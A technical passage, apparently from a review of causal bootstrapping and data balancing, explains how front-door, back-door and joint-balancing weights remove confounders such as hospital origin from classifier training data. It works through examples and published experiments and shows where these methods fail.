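| Ill | Positive | 475 | 1 | 475 | 451.25 |
| Ill | Negative | 25 | 1 | 25 | 23.75 |
| Healthy | Positive | 25 | 0.95 / 0.05 = 19 | 475 | 23.75 |
| Healthy | Negative | 475 | 0.05 / 0.95 ≈ 0.053 | 25 | 1.25 |

In the simulated ill class, half the total weight belongs to patients who were originally healthy. They come mostly from hospital B, which offsets the excess of hospital A patients among the ill and lowers hospital A's share from 95% to 50%. Its share of the simulated healthy class is also 50%, so the hospital no longer predicts the label. The biomarker still does, because it is positive for 95% of the weight in the ill class and 5% in the healthy class.

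The 25 healthy patients with a positive biomarker make up almost half of the simulated ill class. If the analyst draws 500 images for that class, each of the 25 appears 9.5 times on average. The 1,000 weighted patients have an effective sample size of only about 105, meaning they are about as informative as 105 equally weighted patients.

There is another way to see why the hospital ends up balanced. If the analyst keeps the original class sizes, the expected number of copies of an image, adding up all the labels it may receive, is

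P(yₙ) P(zₙ) / P(yₙ, zₙ)

This is the joint-balancing weight with the mediator in place of the confounder. Each copy receives the label y with probability P(y | zₙ), which depends on the biomarker and not on the original label. Front-door resampling is therefore equivalent to balancing the original labels against the biomarker and then replacing them with new ones drawn from P(y | zₙ). Balancing removes the association between biomarker and hospital, because that association ran through the original label. The new labels depend only on the biomarker, so they are also unrelated to the hospital.

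In the example, 95% of the copies of each image with a positive biomarker get the label "ill", whatever the patient's original diagnosis. Training a network to recognise the biomarker in the unweighted data would not have the same effect, because 90.5% of the patients with a positive biomarker come from hospital A, so the network could still improve its predictions by recognising the hospital.

### How closely the mediator should follow the label

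A mediator that agrees with the label more often is not always better. These figures are for 500 ill and 500 healthy patients, as before, with the same rate of agreement in both classes:

| Biomarker agrees with diagnosis | Healthy patients with a positive biomarker | Weight of each (× N) when simulating "ill" | Best accuracy on unconfounded data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100 | 4 | 80% |
| 95% | 25 | 19 | 95% |
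| 99% | 5 | 99 | 99% |

Accuracy is limited because the image contains information about the diagnosis only through the biomarker. Even a network that identifies the biomarker perfectly will be wrong whenever the biomarker and the diagnosis disagree. A more accurate biomarker raises this limit, but it also concentrates half the weight of the simulated class on fewer patients.

The method fails when the biomarker and diagnosis agree for every patient. It uses healthy patients with a positive biomarker to offset the excess of hospital A patients among the ill, but here there are none, so the front-door formula requires images that don't exist. Applying the weights anyway to simulate the "ill" class gives every ill patient a weight of 1 and every healthy patient a weight of 0. The simulated class is then the same as the original, with 95% of its patients still from hospital A.

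### When part of the confounding is on record

Gowda and colleagues derive weights for two more graphs with a mediator. In one of them, the confounder is on record too. The image then depends on the hospital and the biomarker, and the biomarker depends only on the diagnosis:

P(x | do(y)) = Σᵤ Σ_z P(x | u, z) P(z | y) P(u)

Replacing P(x | u, z) with P(x, u, z) / P(u, z) leaves the factor P(z | y) P(u) / P(u, z), so the weight is

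wₙ(y) = P(zₙ | y) / (N P(zₙ | uₙ))

This weight also relabels images, because it includes neither the image's own label nor an indicator. In the example, P(Z = 1) is 90.5% at hospital A and 9.5% at hospital B. The largest weight for simulating "ill" is 0.95 / 0.095 = 10, which applies to the 47 or 48 patients at B with a positive biomarker, about half of whom are ill.

The back-door weights are also valid for this graph. Their largest value is 1 / 0.05 = 20, for the 25 ill patients at B. Using the mediator spreads the weight over about twice as many images, because healthy patients with a positive biomarker also receive weight. But unlike the back-door weights, the mediator weights require assuming that the hospital does not influence the biomarker and that the disease affects the image only through the biomarker.

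The remaining graph has one recorded confounder U and another that nobody recorded. Gowda and colleagues' example is a data set that includes patients' race but not their socioeconomic position. They derive

P(x | do(y)) = Σᵤ Σ_z [Σ_y′ P(x | u, y′, z) P(y′ | u)] P(z | y) P(u)

The bracket adjusts for the unrecorded confounder by using the original label, separately for each value of U. Writing P(x | u, y′, z) as P(x, u, y′, z) / P(u, y′, z) and cancelling gives

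wₙ(y) = P(zₙ | y) / (N P(zₙ | uₙ, yₙ))

For this graph, this weight is the same as the front-door weight. The only arrow into Z comes from Y, so once the label is known, U provides no further information about the mediator. Hence P(zₙ | uₙ, yₙ) = P(zₙ | yₙ), and U drops out of the formula. Recording race therefore does not change the exact weights. In a finite data set, it could make the estimated weights less accurate, because estimating the denominator separately for each value of U leaves fewer examples for each estimate.

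The recorded confounder does matter if it also affects the mediator, as when hospitals measure a biomarker with different tests. Little and Badawy give the weight for a graph of this kind, in which some confounding of label and image remains unrecorded. With U as the recorded variable, it is

wₙ(y) = P(zₙ | uₙ, y) / (N P(zₙ | uₙ, yₙ))

Here U is in the numerator as well. A hospital whose test often gives false positives has a high P(z | u, y) for both diagnoses, and the ratio accounts for this. Gowda and colleagues' weight, which has U only in the denominator, would be wrong for such data. An analyst who suspects that a recorded variable influences the mediator should therefore use Little and Badawy's version.

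### Tests with simulated mediators

Little and Badawy tested the front-door weights on simulated points and handwritten digits, with a mediator in place of the recorded confounder. For the points, label and confounder agreed 98% of the time, and label and mediator 90%. The mediator shifted one coordinate and the confounder shifted the other, by a larger amount. For the digits, the mediator determined whether an image showed a 2 or a 6, and the label matched the digit shown in 95% of cases. The confounder varied continuously and set the brightness. These are the accuracies in percent, with the variation over ten runs:

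| Data | Training set | Confounded test | Unconfounded test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated points | Original | 98 ± 1 | 50 ± 1 |
| | Resampled | 85 ± 2 | 84 ± 1 |
| Digits 2 and 6 | Original | 94 ± 2 | 52 ± 3 |
| | Resampled | 94 ± 1 | 86 ± 3 |

Without the weights, both classifiers performed close to chance when the confounder stopped being informative. The 84% for the resampled points is about as high as any classifier could score, though it is below the 91% that Little and Badawy achieved when the confounder was recorded. The best rule based on the first coordinate would score 84.7% on the unconfounded test, because the mediator disagrees with the label 10% of the time and the first coordinate doesn't reveal the mediator perfectly.

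The digits leave more room for improvement, since a model that recognized every digit would score 95%. The random forest's accuracy fell from 94% to 86% between the two tests, which suggests that it still used brightness to some extent. The few images whose digit and label disagree make up a large part of the resample, and a forest can fit repeated images closely.

In the November 2025 revision of *Mechanism Learning*, Jianqiao Mao and Max Little address the repetition by generating new inputs instead of copying old ones. "Mechanism" is their word for the mediator. For each label they want to simulate, they fit a Gaussian mixture model, which describes a distribution as a sum of bell-shaped clusters. Fitting alternates between estimating how strongly each example belongs to each cluster and updating the clusters' sizes, centres and shapes. They multiply each example's contribution to the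 updates by its front-door weight. They then draw new inputs from each mixture and attach its label to them.

They compared the two kinds of resampling with ordinary training. The simulated points had a continuous mediator this time, and a linear support vector machine, which separates the classes with a straight line, did the classifying. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an image according to the most similar training images, handled the digits. The figures are again accuracies in percent:

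| Data | Training set | Confounded test | Unconfounded test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated points | Original | 85.3 | 78.2 |
| | Causal bootstrapping | 85.5 | 85.4 |
| | Weighted mixture | 85.6 | 85.4 |
| Digits 2 and 6 | Original | 97.0 | 75.6 |
| | Causal bootstrapping | 95.2 | 93.1 |
| | Weighted mixture | 95.1 | 94.1 |

For the points, the best possible rule would score 85.7% on unconfounded data, so neither kind of resampling could have done much better. For the digits, the mixture scored one percentage point higher than causal bootstrapping. Causal bootstrapping reached 93% here, against 86% in Little and Badawy's experiment, which suggests the weights were not the main cause of the random forest's poor performance.

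*Mechanism Learning* also includes a regression task. On the unconfounded test, the mean squared error was 1.16 after ordinary training and 0.66 for both resampling methods. On the confounded test, it was 0.60 after ordinary training and about 2.7 for the resampling methods. For this task, the unconfounded test removed the confounder's effect on the input completely. Resampling only breaks the confounder's link with the label, so the test measures performance under a larger change than resampling simulates.

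### Brain haemorrhages on CT scans

*Mechanism Learning* applies its method to real images only once, to detect bleeding inside the skull. The data are 82 sets of CT scans with 36 slices each. Two radiologists classified each slice as normal or as one of five types of haemorrhage, and outlined the region of the bleeding. The diagnosis is the label and the outlined region is the mediator. Possible confounders include scanner settings, hospital procedures and the patient's age, none of which the method uses. Because the region is an image, Mao and Little trained a network to compress it into ten numbers before estimating P(z | y).

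Mao and Little had no unconfounded scans for the evaluation, so they also used front-door resampling to make an "unconfounded" test set. They drew it from the same mixture models as the training set and assumed that samples from these models resemble scans without confounding.

The evidence is considerably weaker because the network trained on the mixture was tested on data drawn in the same way as its training data, while the ordinary network was tested on a different distribution from the one it was trained on. This difference would favour the mixture even if the causal graph were wrong and the weights distorted the data. The mixture's advantage on this test shows that the two distributions differ, which was already certain from the weights.

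Mao and Little report the F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of cases detected, and is 1 for a perfect classifier:

| Training set | Original scans | Test set from the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.935 | 0.840 |
| Causal bootstrapping | 0.882 | 0.900 |
| Weighted mixture | 0.918 | 0.976 |

The network trained on the mixture did better on artificial scans than on real ones. On real scans, the network with ordinary training did best. It may have used a shortcut, but the other two networks might also have lost accuracy because their training images were repeated or artificial. Scans from a hospital that contributed no training data would be a fairer test.

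The outlined regions also probably cannot do what the method requires. A normal slice has no bleeding to outline, so its region should be blank, and the mediator then perfectly separates normal slices from those with a haemorrhage. As with the biomarker that always agreed with the diagnosis, exact front-door weights would never relabel a normal slice as a haemorrhage, or the reverse, so any confounding between the two would remain. Compression into ten numbers and smooth density estimates can make the groups appear to overlap, but that overlap is an artefact of the estimation. The method is more likely to remove confounding among the five types of haemorrhage, because regions of different types may resemble each other.

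### Finding a real mediator

The experiments in the three papers give little support for the claim in *Mechanism Learning* that the front-door graph is ubiquitous. Their only real mediator is the outlined regions in the CT scans. Little and Badawy simulated their mediators, and so did Gowda and colleagues. The networks that Gowda and colleagues trained kept their performance on chest X-rays when the link with the hospital was reversed, but they relied on artificial biomarkers.

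Economists have not found the criterion easy to apply either. Bellemare and Bloem (2020), in *The Paper of How*, reported that social scientists, and economists in particular, had resisted adding it to their standard methods. In a later version, Bellemare, Bloem and Wexler (2024) argue that the conditions do hold when estimating whether agreeing to share an Uber or Lyft ride affects the tip. Passengers who agree to share may differ from others in many unrecorded ways, such as how careful they are with money. But whether they actually share the ride, which is the mediator, depends on the company's matching algorithm, so the mediator varies in ways that the passengers' characteristics do not explain.

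A biomarker can serve as the mediator only if it accounts for everything the disease does to the image and still disagrees with the diagnosis in a reasonable number of patients. Biomarkers rarely meet both requirements. A blood marker of inflammation may reveal pneumonia without causing the shadow on the X-ray, in which case it is not on the path from disease to image and is not a mediator. A measurement of the affected lung tissue is on that path, but it may determine the diagnosis so completely that the data lack the disagreement needed to estimate the weights.

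The hospital must also not influence the biomarker except through the diagnosis. The abstract of *A Deconfounding Method for Reverse Causal Inference* (2026), a conference version of *Mechanism Learning*, describes the mediator as independent of the unrecorded confounders. Taken literally, this is impossible in the front-door graph if the confounder influences the label, which influences the mediator. The mediator only has to be independent of the confounders among patients with the same diagnosis. Even this condition fails if one hospital admits sicker patients, because its pneumonia patients will tend to have higher levels of the marker than those elsewhere. The Mount Sinai inpatients in Zech and colleagues' study would be a likely example.

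In the extreme case, where the marker reflects only the hospital, the weights reproduce the hospital's original frequency in each simulated class (95% and 5% in the worked example), so the resample is as confounded as the original data. Without hospital codes, the analyst would not notice the problem.

*Proximal Identification and Estimation in Front-Door Causal Structures with Unobserved Confounding* (2026) addresses mediators that share a hidden cause with the label, using two additional recorded variables that carry information about that cause. In one simulation, a treatment lowers the chance of the mediator from 80% to 40% for most people, but raises it from 30% to 90% for the tenth of the population with the hidden factor. The paper compares its method with an ordinary front-door estimator, which wrongly assumes that the mediator is unconfounded. The paper estimates treatment effects,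 so applying its idea to a classifier's training data would require deriving weights from it.

Some recent image classifiers use the network's own features as the mediator instead of a recorded variable. *CausalFSFG* (2025), a method for telling similar categories apart from few examples, treats the image as the cause, its features as the mediator and the label as the effect. It therefore estimates P(y | do(x)), reversing the causal direction used in causal bootstrapping. *Bridge* (2026), a method for making models work on data from new sources, also uses a front-door adjustment with the image as the cause. It approximates the sums by averaging over features and images during training, so it does not produce a corrected data set that another learning algorithm could use.

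Taking the mediator from the image also brings back the problem of perfect agreement. If the features are a fixed function of the image, each image occurs with only one set of features. The front-door formula uses the probability of a label when one image's features are paired with a different image. The training data contain no such pairs, so the network has to extrapolate.

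## What the causal model must get right

Causal reweighting requires a correct causal graph, an identifiable interventional distribution, data for every combination of label and confounder, and accurate records of the confounder. A program can compute weights from any graph and any table of counts, without warning that the graph is wrong. The resampled data may look balanced and still contain the old shortcut, or a new one that the weights created. Even when all four requirements are met, a classifier can fail because the weights depend only on the label and the recorded variables, while the network learns from the image.

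### Adjusting for a variable that should be left alone

A missing confounder is the most familiar error in a causal graph. If pneumonia patients are also older than other patients, and age shows in the image, a network trained on data balanced by hospital can still use age to predict pneumonia.

Adding more variables to be safe can also do harm. Little and Badawy give two conditions for back-door adjustment. The variables must block every path that enters the label through an arrow, and none of them may be a *descendant* of the label, which is a variable the label influences directly or indirectly. You can't tell from a table of counts whether a variable meets the second condition, because an effect of the disease is associated with the diagnosis just as a confounder is.

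Suppose that half of 1,000 patients have pneumonia and half have a pacemaker, which is visible in the X-ray, and that having one is unrelated to having the other. Doctors admit 90% of patients who have both, 50% of those who have one and 10% of those who have neither. Admission is a common effect of pneumonia and whatever the pacemaker treats. The data need no correction, but 70% of admitted patients have pneumonia, compared with 30% of those not admitted, so an analyst might mistake admission for a confounder. Joint balancing would give a weight of 0.71 to admitted patients with pneumonia and to patients without pneumonia who were not admitted, and a weight of 1.67 to everybody else.

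| | Admitted | Not admitted | Total before weighting | Total after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill, pacemaker | 225 | 25 | 250 | 202 |
| Ill, no pacemaker | 125 | 125 | 250 | 298 |
| Healthy, pacemaker | 125 | 125 | 250 | 298 |
| Healthy, no pacemaker | 25 | 225 | 250 | 202 |

After weighting, 40% of the ill and 60% of the healthy have a pacemaker. This is because the weights reduce the number of admitted ill patients and increase the number of admitted healthy patients, and most admitted patients in both groups have pacemakers. A network trained on the weighted data would learn that a pacemaker is a sign of healthy lungs, a shortcut that the original data did not contain.

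### Targets that the data cannot determine

Even a correct graph is sometimes not enough to compute valid weights, because the interventional distribution is not identifiable. In these cases, causal models with the same graph can fit the data equally well but imply different interventional distributions.

Suppose half of the patients are ill, and a bright mark appears in 80% of ill patients' images and 20% of healthy patients' images. Two causal models fit these data. In the first, the disease causes the mark, so P(mark | do(ill)) is 80%. In the second, half of the patients attend a hospital whose scanner marks every image, and no other scanner leaves a mark. The disease affects 80% of that hospital's patients and 20% of patients elsewhere, but nobody recorded the hospital. Setting the label by experiment wouldn't change which hospital a patient attends, so P(mark | do(ill)) is 50%. Both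 models produce the same table of labels and images, so no weights computed from that table alone can be right for both.

A computer can check this assumption from the graph. Pearl's do-calculus has three rules for turning expressions that contain do(y) into ordinary probabilities. The rules are complete, so if no sequence of them removes the do(y), the distribution is not identifiable. An algorithm by Shpitser and Pearl either finds the formula or proves that none exists. If none exists, the analyst has to record another variable, such as the hospital or a mediator.

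### Groups with no patients

An identifiable formula works only if the data contain patients to copy. Makar and colleagues therefore assume *overlap*, which means that every combination of label and confounder that would occur if the two were independent also occurs in the data.

Take the 1,000 X-rays again, but let hospital B have no ill patients:

| | Patients | Back-door weight (× N) | Total weight |
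|---|---|---|---|
| Ill, hospital A | 640 | 1.25 | 800 |
| Ill, hospital B | 0 | 1 / 0 | none |
| Healthy, hospital A | 160 | 5 | 800 |
| Healthy, hospital B | 200 | 1 | 200 |

The program never has to compute the impossible weight because the data contain no ill patients from hospital B. In the data set it produces, hospital A supplies all of the ill and 80% of the healthy, so every image from B still comes from a healthy patient. The AUC of a classifier that detects only the hospital falls from 0.78 to 0.60 instead of 0.50. This problem can be detected by adding up the weights for each class, which should total 1,000. Those for the ill total only 800. If all the ill came from A and all the healthy from B, every back-door weight would be 1, and resampling would leave the confounding unchanged.

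The analyst can look for ill patients from hospital B, or drop B and accept that the correction won't apply to it. Front-door weights instead need every mediator value to occur with every label. If that holds, they work even when one hospital sends only ill patients and the other only healthy ones.

Overlap becomes harder to achieve as the confounder gets more detailed. Ten yes-or-no attributes and a binary label make 2,048 groups, so a dataset of 1,000 X-rays leaves more than half of them empty. When the confounder is itself part of the image, as in Puli and colleagues' work, most groups contain at most one example. Estimating P(y | u) with a model avoids having to count examples in each group, but the model then has to extrapolate to missing combinations from similar ones.

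### Errors in the recorded confounder

Weights computed from wrong hospital codes balance the codes and not the hospitals. Suppose that 10% of the codes in the original example are wrong, at random. Of the 100 ill patients now listed under hospital B, 64 really come from A, and the weights treat them as the scarce patients who should count for more. These are hospital A's true shares of each class:

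| | Ill | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Before weighting | 94% | 50% |
| Weighted with correct codes | 80% | 80% |
| Weighted with 10% wrong codes | 90% | 69% |

Nearly half of the original difference remains. The analyst would not notice, because the recorded codes come out perfectly balanced.

Combining imperfect records can also hide a correlation. In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) construct an example with eight captioned pictures. One detector records a person's perceived gender and occupation from the image, and another records them from the caption. Gender and occupation are uncorrelated if an attribute counts as present whenever either detector finds it, but their correlation is 0.58 in the image records and −0.60 in the caption records. A model that learns from images and captions could pick up both associations, so Alabdulmohsin and colleagues remove the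 correlation for every pairing of image and caption records.

### When the input causes the label

Joint balancing, which makes the label and confounder independent, can fail even when the analyst knows the confounder, has recorded it without error and has patients in every group. In *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) work out when it succeeds.

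The direction of the arrow between label and input matters a good deal. In an *anti-causal* task, the label causes the input, as when pneumonia changes an X-ray. In a *causal* task, the input causes the label, as when the text of a product review leads readers to rate it helpful. The classifier predicts the label from the input in both cases.

Schrouff and colleagues divide the input into three parts. The core part has a causal connection with the label but not with the confounder, the background part has one with the confounder but not with the label, and the mixed part has one with both. In a photograph of a bear, these might be the animal's shape, the snow behind it, and the colour of its fur, which varies with the habitat. They want a model to be *risk-invariant*, meaning that its expected loss stays the same when the association between label and confounder changes and everything else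 stays fixed. Training on jointly balanced data produces such a model if two conditions hold in those data:

- Among examples with the same label, the core part is independent of the confounder.
- Once the core part is known, the rest of the input provides no further information about the label.

The first condition implies that the distribution of the core part for a given label doesn't depend on which confounder values accompany that label. The joint distribution of the core part and the label is therefore the same however strong the association is. The second condition implies that the best predictor on the balanced data uses only the core part, so its loss is also the same however strong the association is.

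Schrouff and colleagues call this predictor optimal as well as invariant, but it is optimal only in its worst-case loss. A classifier that also recognises the hospital does better on the original confounded data. The predictor's loss must stay constant across a set of distributions that includes the balanced one, and no other classifier does better on the balanced distribution. Therefore, no classifier can have a lower worst-case loss across the set.

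Both conditions hold if, in the original data, the core part is independent of the confounder given the label, and the rest of the input is independent of the label and the core part given the confounder. The X-ray example satisfies these independence requirements as long as the hospital leaves its own separate marks on the image. Causal tasks usually do not satisfy them, because their label is caused by both the text and whatever links the label to the confounder. Even if text and confounder are unrelated overall, they can be associated among reviews with the same rating.

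This is also why balancing is not the same as deleting an arrow from the graph. If nothing connected the confounder to the label in a causal task, the core part of the text would be independent of the confounder. In the balanced data, its distribution is instead

Q(core | u) = Σ_y P(core | y, u) P(y)

where Q is the distribution after balancing. This generally changes with u, because core and confounder are associated once the label is fixed. The pacemaker table gives an example, if the task is to predict admission from the pacemaker and pneumonia is the confounder. Balancing admission against pneumonia made pacemakers and pneumonia dependent, although they had been independent. Schrouff and colleagues confirmed the effect in a simulation. After balancing, a statistical test found no association between label and confounder (p = 0.34), but a clear one between input and confounder (p < 0.0001),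 which had started out independent.

### Four tests of joint balancing

In their main experiments, Schrouff and colleagues used two kinds of data. For the anti-causal task, a network had to tell whether a handwritten digit was below 5. Red or blue noise covered the top of each image, and in the confounded data 95% of the low digits had red noise and 90% of the high ones blue. For the causal task, a language model predicted from the text of Amazon reviews whether readers had found them helpful. The confounder added "xxxx" or "yyyy" to common words such as "the" and "my". The table gives accuracies in percent:

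| Task | Training data | Test data like the training data | Unconfounded test data | Worst group, unconfounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Confounded | 93.7 | 71.7 | 38.0 |
| Digits | Jointly balanced | 87.1 | 88.0 | 83.6 |
| Reviews | Only the classes balanced | 65.8 | 55.8 | 9.2 |
| Reviews | Jointly balanced | 57.4 | 58.3 | 39.9 |
| Digits, second confounder | Jointly balanced for the noise | 76.9 | 64.7 | 55.5 |
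| Digits, entangled noise | Jointly balanced | 90.3 | 67.2 | 0.0 |

Balancing worked for the plain digits, as the theory predicts. A simple classifier could identify the noise colour with 99.6% accuracy from the internal features of the network trained on confounded data, but it did no better than chance with the network trained on balanced data.

For the reviews, balancing made the model fairer to the worst group, but accuracy on data like the training data fell from 65.8% to 57.4%. That drop overstates the harm from balancing, because the suffixes contributed to the 65.8%. On unconfounded reviews, the jointly balanced model was slightly ahead. Still, 58% is a poor result, and the effect of adding a penalty to the training, which Schrouff and colleagues tested, is better evidence that balancing lost useful information.

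In the third task, a green cross on the left or right of the image was also correlated with the label. After the noise was balanced, the network could still use the cross as a shortcut. Balancing reduced the correlation between the cross and the noise from −0.60 to −0.16 but did not remove it, so the network's reliance on the cross also made it treat the two noise colours differently. The weights were right for the noise, but the causal graph was missing a confounder.

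### Entangled features

In the last task, the colour of the noise depended on both the label and the confounder. One colour appeared only when both were 0, so every image with that colour in the balanced training data had label 0. In the test images, colour was unrelated to the label. The network apparently still relied on it, and misclassified nearly every image in one of the four groups.

Puli and colleagues had already identified the general problem that label and confounder can be independent overall but dependent given the image. Schrouff and colleagues work through a small example of this, which also fits X-rays. Suppose an image is hazy if the patient has pneumonia or the scanner is old, and clear otherwise. Half of the patients have pneumonia and half are scanned on the old machine, with no association between the two, so balancing the data would change nothing.

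Patients with pneumonia have hazy images on both scanners, while healthy patients have hazy images on the old scanner and clear ones on the new. All four groups are equally common. The best classifier that sees only the image therefore gives a hazy image a 67% probability of pneumonia and a clear image 0%. If we also know the scanner, a hazy image from the new one means the patient certainly has pneumonia, while a hazy image from the old one means only a 50% probability. The image-only classifier's average score is 67% on the old scanner and 33% on the new one, although half of each scanner's patients have pneumonia. If the old scanner later serves mostly healthy patients, its average score will be even further from the true rate.

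Puli and colleagues' remedy is to search, after weighting, for features that make the confounder uninformative about the label. The hazy X-rays have no such feature because each image provides only one bit of information, but real images have more features to choose from. In one simulation with entangled inputs, ordinary training scored 84% on held-out training data and 39% when the association was reversed. Weighting followed by the search scored 58% on the reversed data, where the best linear rule of this kind would score 62%. On chest X-rays from two collections, with a 90% link between collection and diagnosis, ordinary training scored 37% after the link was reversed, and the full procedure scored 61%. Guessing would score 50%. Comparing the full procedure with ordinary training doesn't separate the contribution of the weights from that of the search.

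Theories of debiasing often rule out entanglement by assumption. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) assumes that a network's output is the sum of a function of the core features and a function of the spurious features, and that the two functions share no parameters. This simplifies the mathematics, but the output cannot be split this way for the hazy X-rays.

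### Combining balancing with a penalty

When balancing is not enough, an obvious next step is a *regularizer*, a term in the training loss that penalises unwanted behaviour. Schrouff and colleagues penalised the maximum mean discrepancy, which measures how much the distribution of the network's outputs differs between confounder values. The penalty can require the outputs to be independent of the confounder overall, or only among examples with the same label.

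For the Amazon reviews, the overall penalty worked well without balancing. In the original data, the core part of the text has no association with the suffixes, so a network can satisfy the penalty by ignoring the suffixes and keeping everything else. With a strong enough penalty, accuracy stayed almost the same when the association between label and suffix changed. The same penalty worked badly on balanced data, because balancing had made the core text depend on the suffixes and the network could only satisfy the penalty by discarding useful evidence. Medium penalties made the model trained on balanced data less invariant, and at similar strengths that model was less accurate than the one trained on the original data.

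Makar and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion for an anti-causal task, and both are right. When hospital A has more pneumonia, real signs of pneumonia are more common in its images, so a network with an overall penalty has to suppress them. After balancing, both hospitals have the same share of ill patients and the penalty costs nothing. Makar and colleagues prove that using the penalty without the weights gives biased estimates. The combinations come out as follows, provided that there is no second confounder:

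| Task | Outputs must be independent of the confounder | Effect on original data | Effect on balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label causes input | Overall | Discards evidence | Harmless |
| Label causes input | Among examples with the same label | Harmless | Harmless |
| Input causes label | Overall | Harmless | Discards evidence |

On the digits, Schrouff and colleagues penalised dependence among examples with the same label. The penalty made little difference on the plain digits and markedly improved worst-group performance on the entangled ones. With the green cross, it did worse than balancing alone. The network seems to have relied entirely on the cross, and worst-group performance fell to chance.

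### Diagnosing a failure in CelebA

These different responses can help when nobody knows the full graph. Schrouff and colleagues tried this by training several networks to detect blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which about half of the women but only 7% of the men are blond. They then tested the networks on balanced images. The equalized-odds gap is the difference between a network's average outputs for men and women with the same hair label, and would be 0 for a network that treats them alike.

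| Training | Accuracy (%) | Worst group (%) | Equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 79.1 | 31.4 | 0.243 |
| Balanced data | 83.9 | 67.4 | 0.125 |
| Balanced data, pretrained network | 87.4 | 72.6 | 0.111 |
| Original data with penalty | 81.3 | 14.6 | 0.001 |

Balancing helped a lot but left a 16-point gap between average and worst-group accuracy. Schrouff and colleagues considered three explanations: the network's internal features were poor, the images were entangled, or there was another confounder. To test the first, they started from a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. Accuracy improved, but the equalized-odds gap barely changed, so poor features were probably not the main problem.

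They then trained on the original data with the penalty. If the images were entangled, they expected performance to level off as the penalty grew. If there was a second confounder, they expected worst-group performance to collapse, as it had with the green cross. It did collapse, to 14.6%, even though the equalized-odds gap almost vanished. A network can produce both results by missing most blond people of both sexes.

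Schrouff and colleagues concluded that another confounder was likely. The evidence is suggestive but not decisive. Performance also levelled off, worst-group accuracy varied by 17 points between runs, and none of the other recorded attributes showed a major correlation with hair colour in the balanced data. A later paper, *DDB* (2025), offers a candidate. It points out that blond hair in CelebA also often occurs with long and wavy hair, and generates pictures of people with short, straight blond hair to break the link.

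### Balancing many attributes at once

Because one confounder may hide another, one approach is to balance every recorded variable. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues tried this with CLIP, a type of model that learns to match images with captions, to remove the association between perceived gender and occupation. They trained more than 150 models.

Filling every group is impossible with so many attributes, so the algorithm from Alabdulmohsin and colleagues works on pairs of one attribute and one label. It keeps the weights as close to uniform as possible while bringing the covariance of each pair close to zero. For two yes-or-no variables, zero covariance means independence. The number of constraints grows with the number of attributes times the number of labels, whereas the number of groups doubles with every attribute. However, combinations of attributes may still predict the label. The team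 used the weights to select about 90% of the data for training.

They also tested whether it helps to balance *proxies*, which may connect gender with occupation indirectly. For example, a cockpit looks like a machine, so if machines tend to appear with men elsewhere in the data, a model may still associate pilots with men. They used a language model to generate a list of 42 proxies, including briefcases, tools and sewing. Removing the proxies' correlation with gender reduced the models' bias towards "man" or "woman" for unrelated pictures. But gender and occupation were more strongly associated than when only those two had been balanced, probably because the algorithm could not satisfy all the constraints at once.

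A classifier's outputs can depend on gender through a proxy associated with both gender and the core features of an occupation, even when gender and occupation are independent. Balancing the proxies blocks this path only if the list of proxies is complete. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues warn that an incomplete list can even increase the dependence.

In a larger run with a newer architecture and filtered data, balancing with proxies reduced the biggest gender gap for any occupation from 38.8 to 29.9 points on one set of face photographs and from 28.4 to 20.5 on everyday scenes. Image classification and retrieval improved slightly. The remaining gaps are large, and Alabdulmohsin and colleagues recommend combining balancing with other methods.

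More recent papers try to avoid balancing every attribute. *UNMASK* (2026) first finds the attributes that correlate with the label, then tests which of them a trained text classifier uses, since the classifier may rely on only some of them. *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (2025) deals with several confounders that nobody has identified or labelled, so weights can't be computed from them. It alters images until the classifier changes its answer, which reveals the features the classifier relies on.

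In *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, Pfeuffer, Rane and colleagues (2026) consider it infeasible to balance many variables at once, and awkward to balance continuous ones such as age, which first have to be divided into ranges. Instead, they add the recorded variables to the network's final layer, much like control variables in a regression. They also warn against removing every association with a variable like age. Ageing changes the brain, and some of those changes may raise the risk of disease, so a method that makes predictions from brain scans independent of age can discard part of what doctors want to detect.

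### Assumptions without a graph

Little and Badawy acknowledge that having to know the causal graph is a limitation, especially where the graph is ambiguous. They respond that large parts of it can be left unspecified, as with front-door weights. They also suggest that algorithms could infer some of the rest from data.

The defence is sound but limited, because the difficult assumptions are usually about missing arrows. Front-door weights, for example, depend on the absence of an arrow from the unrecorded confounders to the mediator. An analyst can leave part of a graph blank without assuming anything about it, but omitting an arrow between two variables in the graph is a definite claim about the world.

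Methods without a stated graph also depend on such claims. Schrouff and colleagues treat upsampling, subsampling, resampling and loss weighting as different ways of reaching the same balanced distribution. Upsampling by admission status would therefore create the same pacemaker shortcut, and it cannot fill an empty group or correct a wrong hospital code either. Gowda and colleagues find that upsampling can remove the confounding when the confounder is recorded, removes only part of it when a second confounder is unrecorded, and cannot be used when no confounder is recorded. They also criticise methods that generate new images to counter a bias the analyst must specify in advance, because the analyst may specify it wrongly.

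Drawing the graph allows other people to examine its assumptions, though it does not make them true. A doctor who sees an arrow from admission to pneumonia can object that patients are admitted because they are ill. The same doctor would find nothing wrong with a table showing that 70% of admitted patients have pneumonia.

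## Upsampling, subsampling and subgroup reweighting

An analyst can also rebalance the 1,000 X-rays without a causal graph by deciding how many images each of the four groups should contribute. Repeating images, discarding them and weighting their losses can all produce the same proportions, although these methods may affect a neural network differently. The simple schemes are easiest to compare by their target group sizes.

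### Target group sizes

*Class balancing* makes the labels equally common and ignores the hospital. If the total stays at 1,000, there are 500 ill and 500 healthy patients. Patients with the same label all get the same weight, so hospital A still supplies 94% of the ill and 50% of the healthy, and a classifier that identifies only the hospital still has an AUC of 0.72. After class balancing, a patient with the lung shadow has an 85% probability of being ill at A and 26% at B, compared with 92% and 43% in the original data, so identifying the hospital is as useful for the network's predictions as before.

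*Equal group sizes* account for the hospital. The analyst can weight or resample the data to 250 images per group, or subsample every group to 40 images, the size of the smallest, which discards 840 images.

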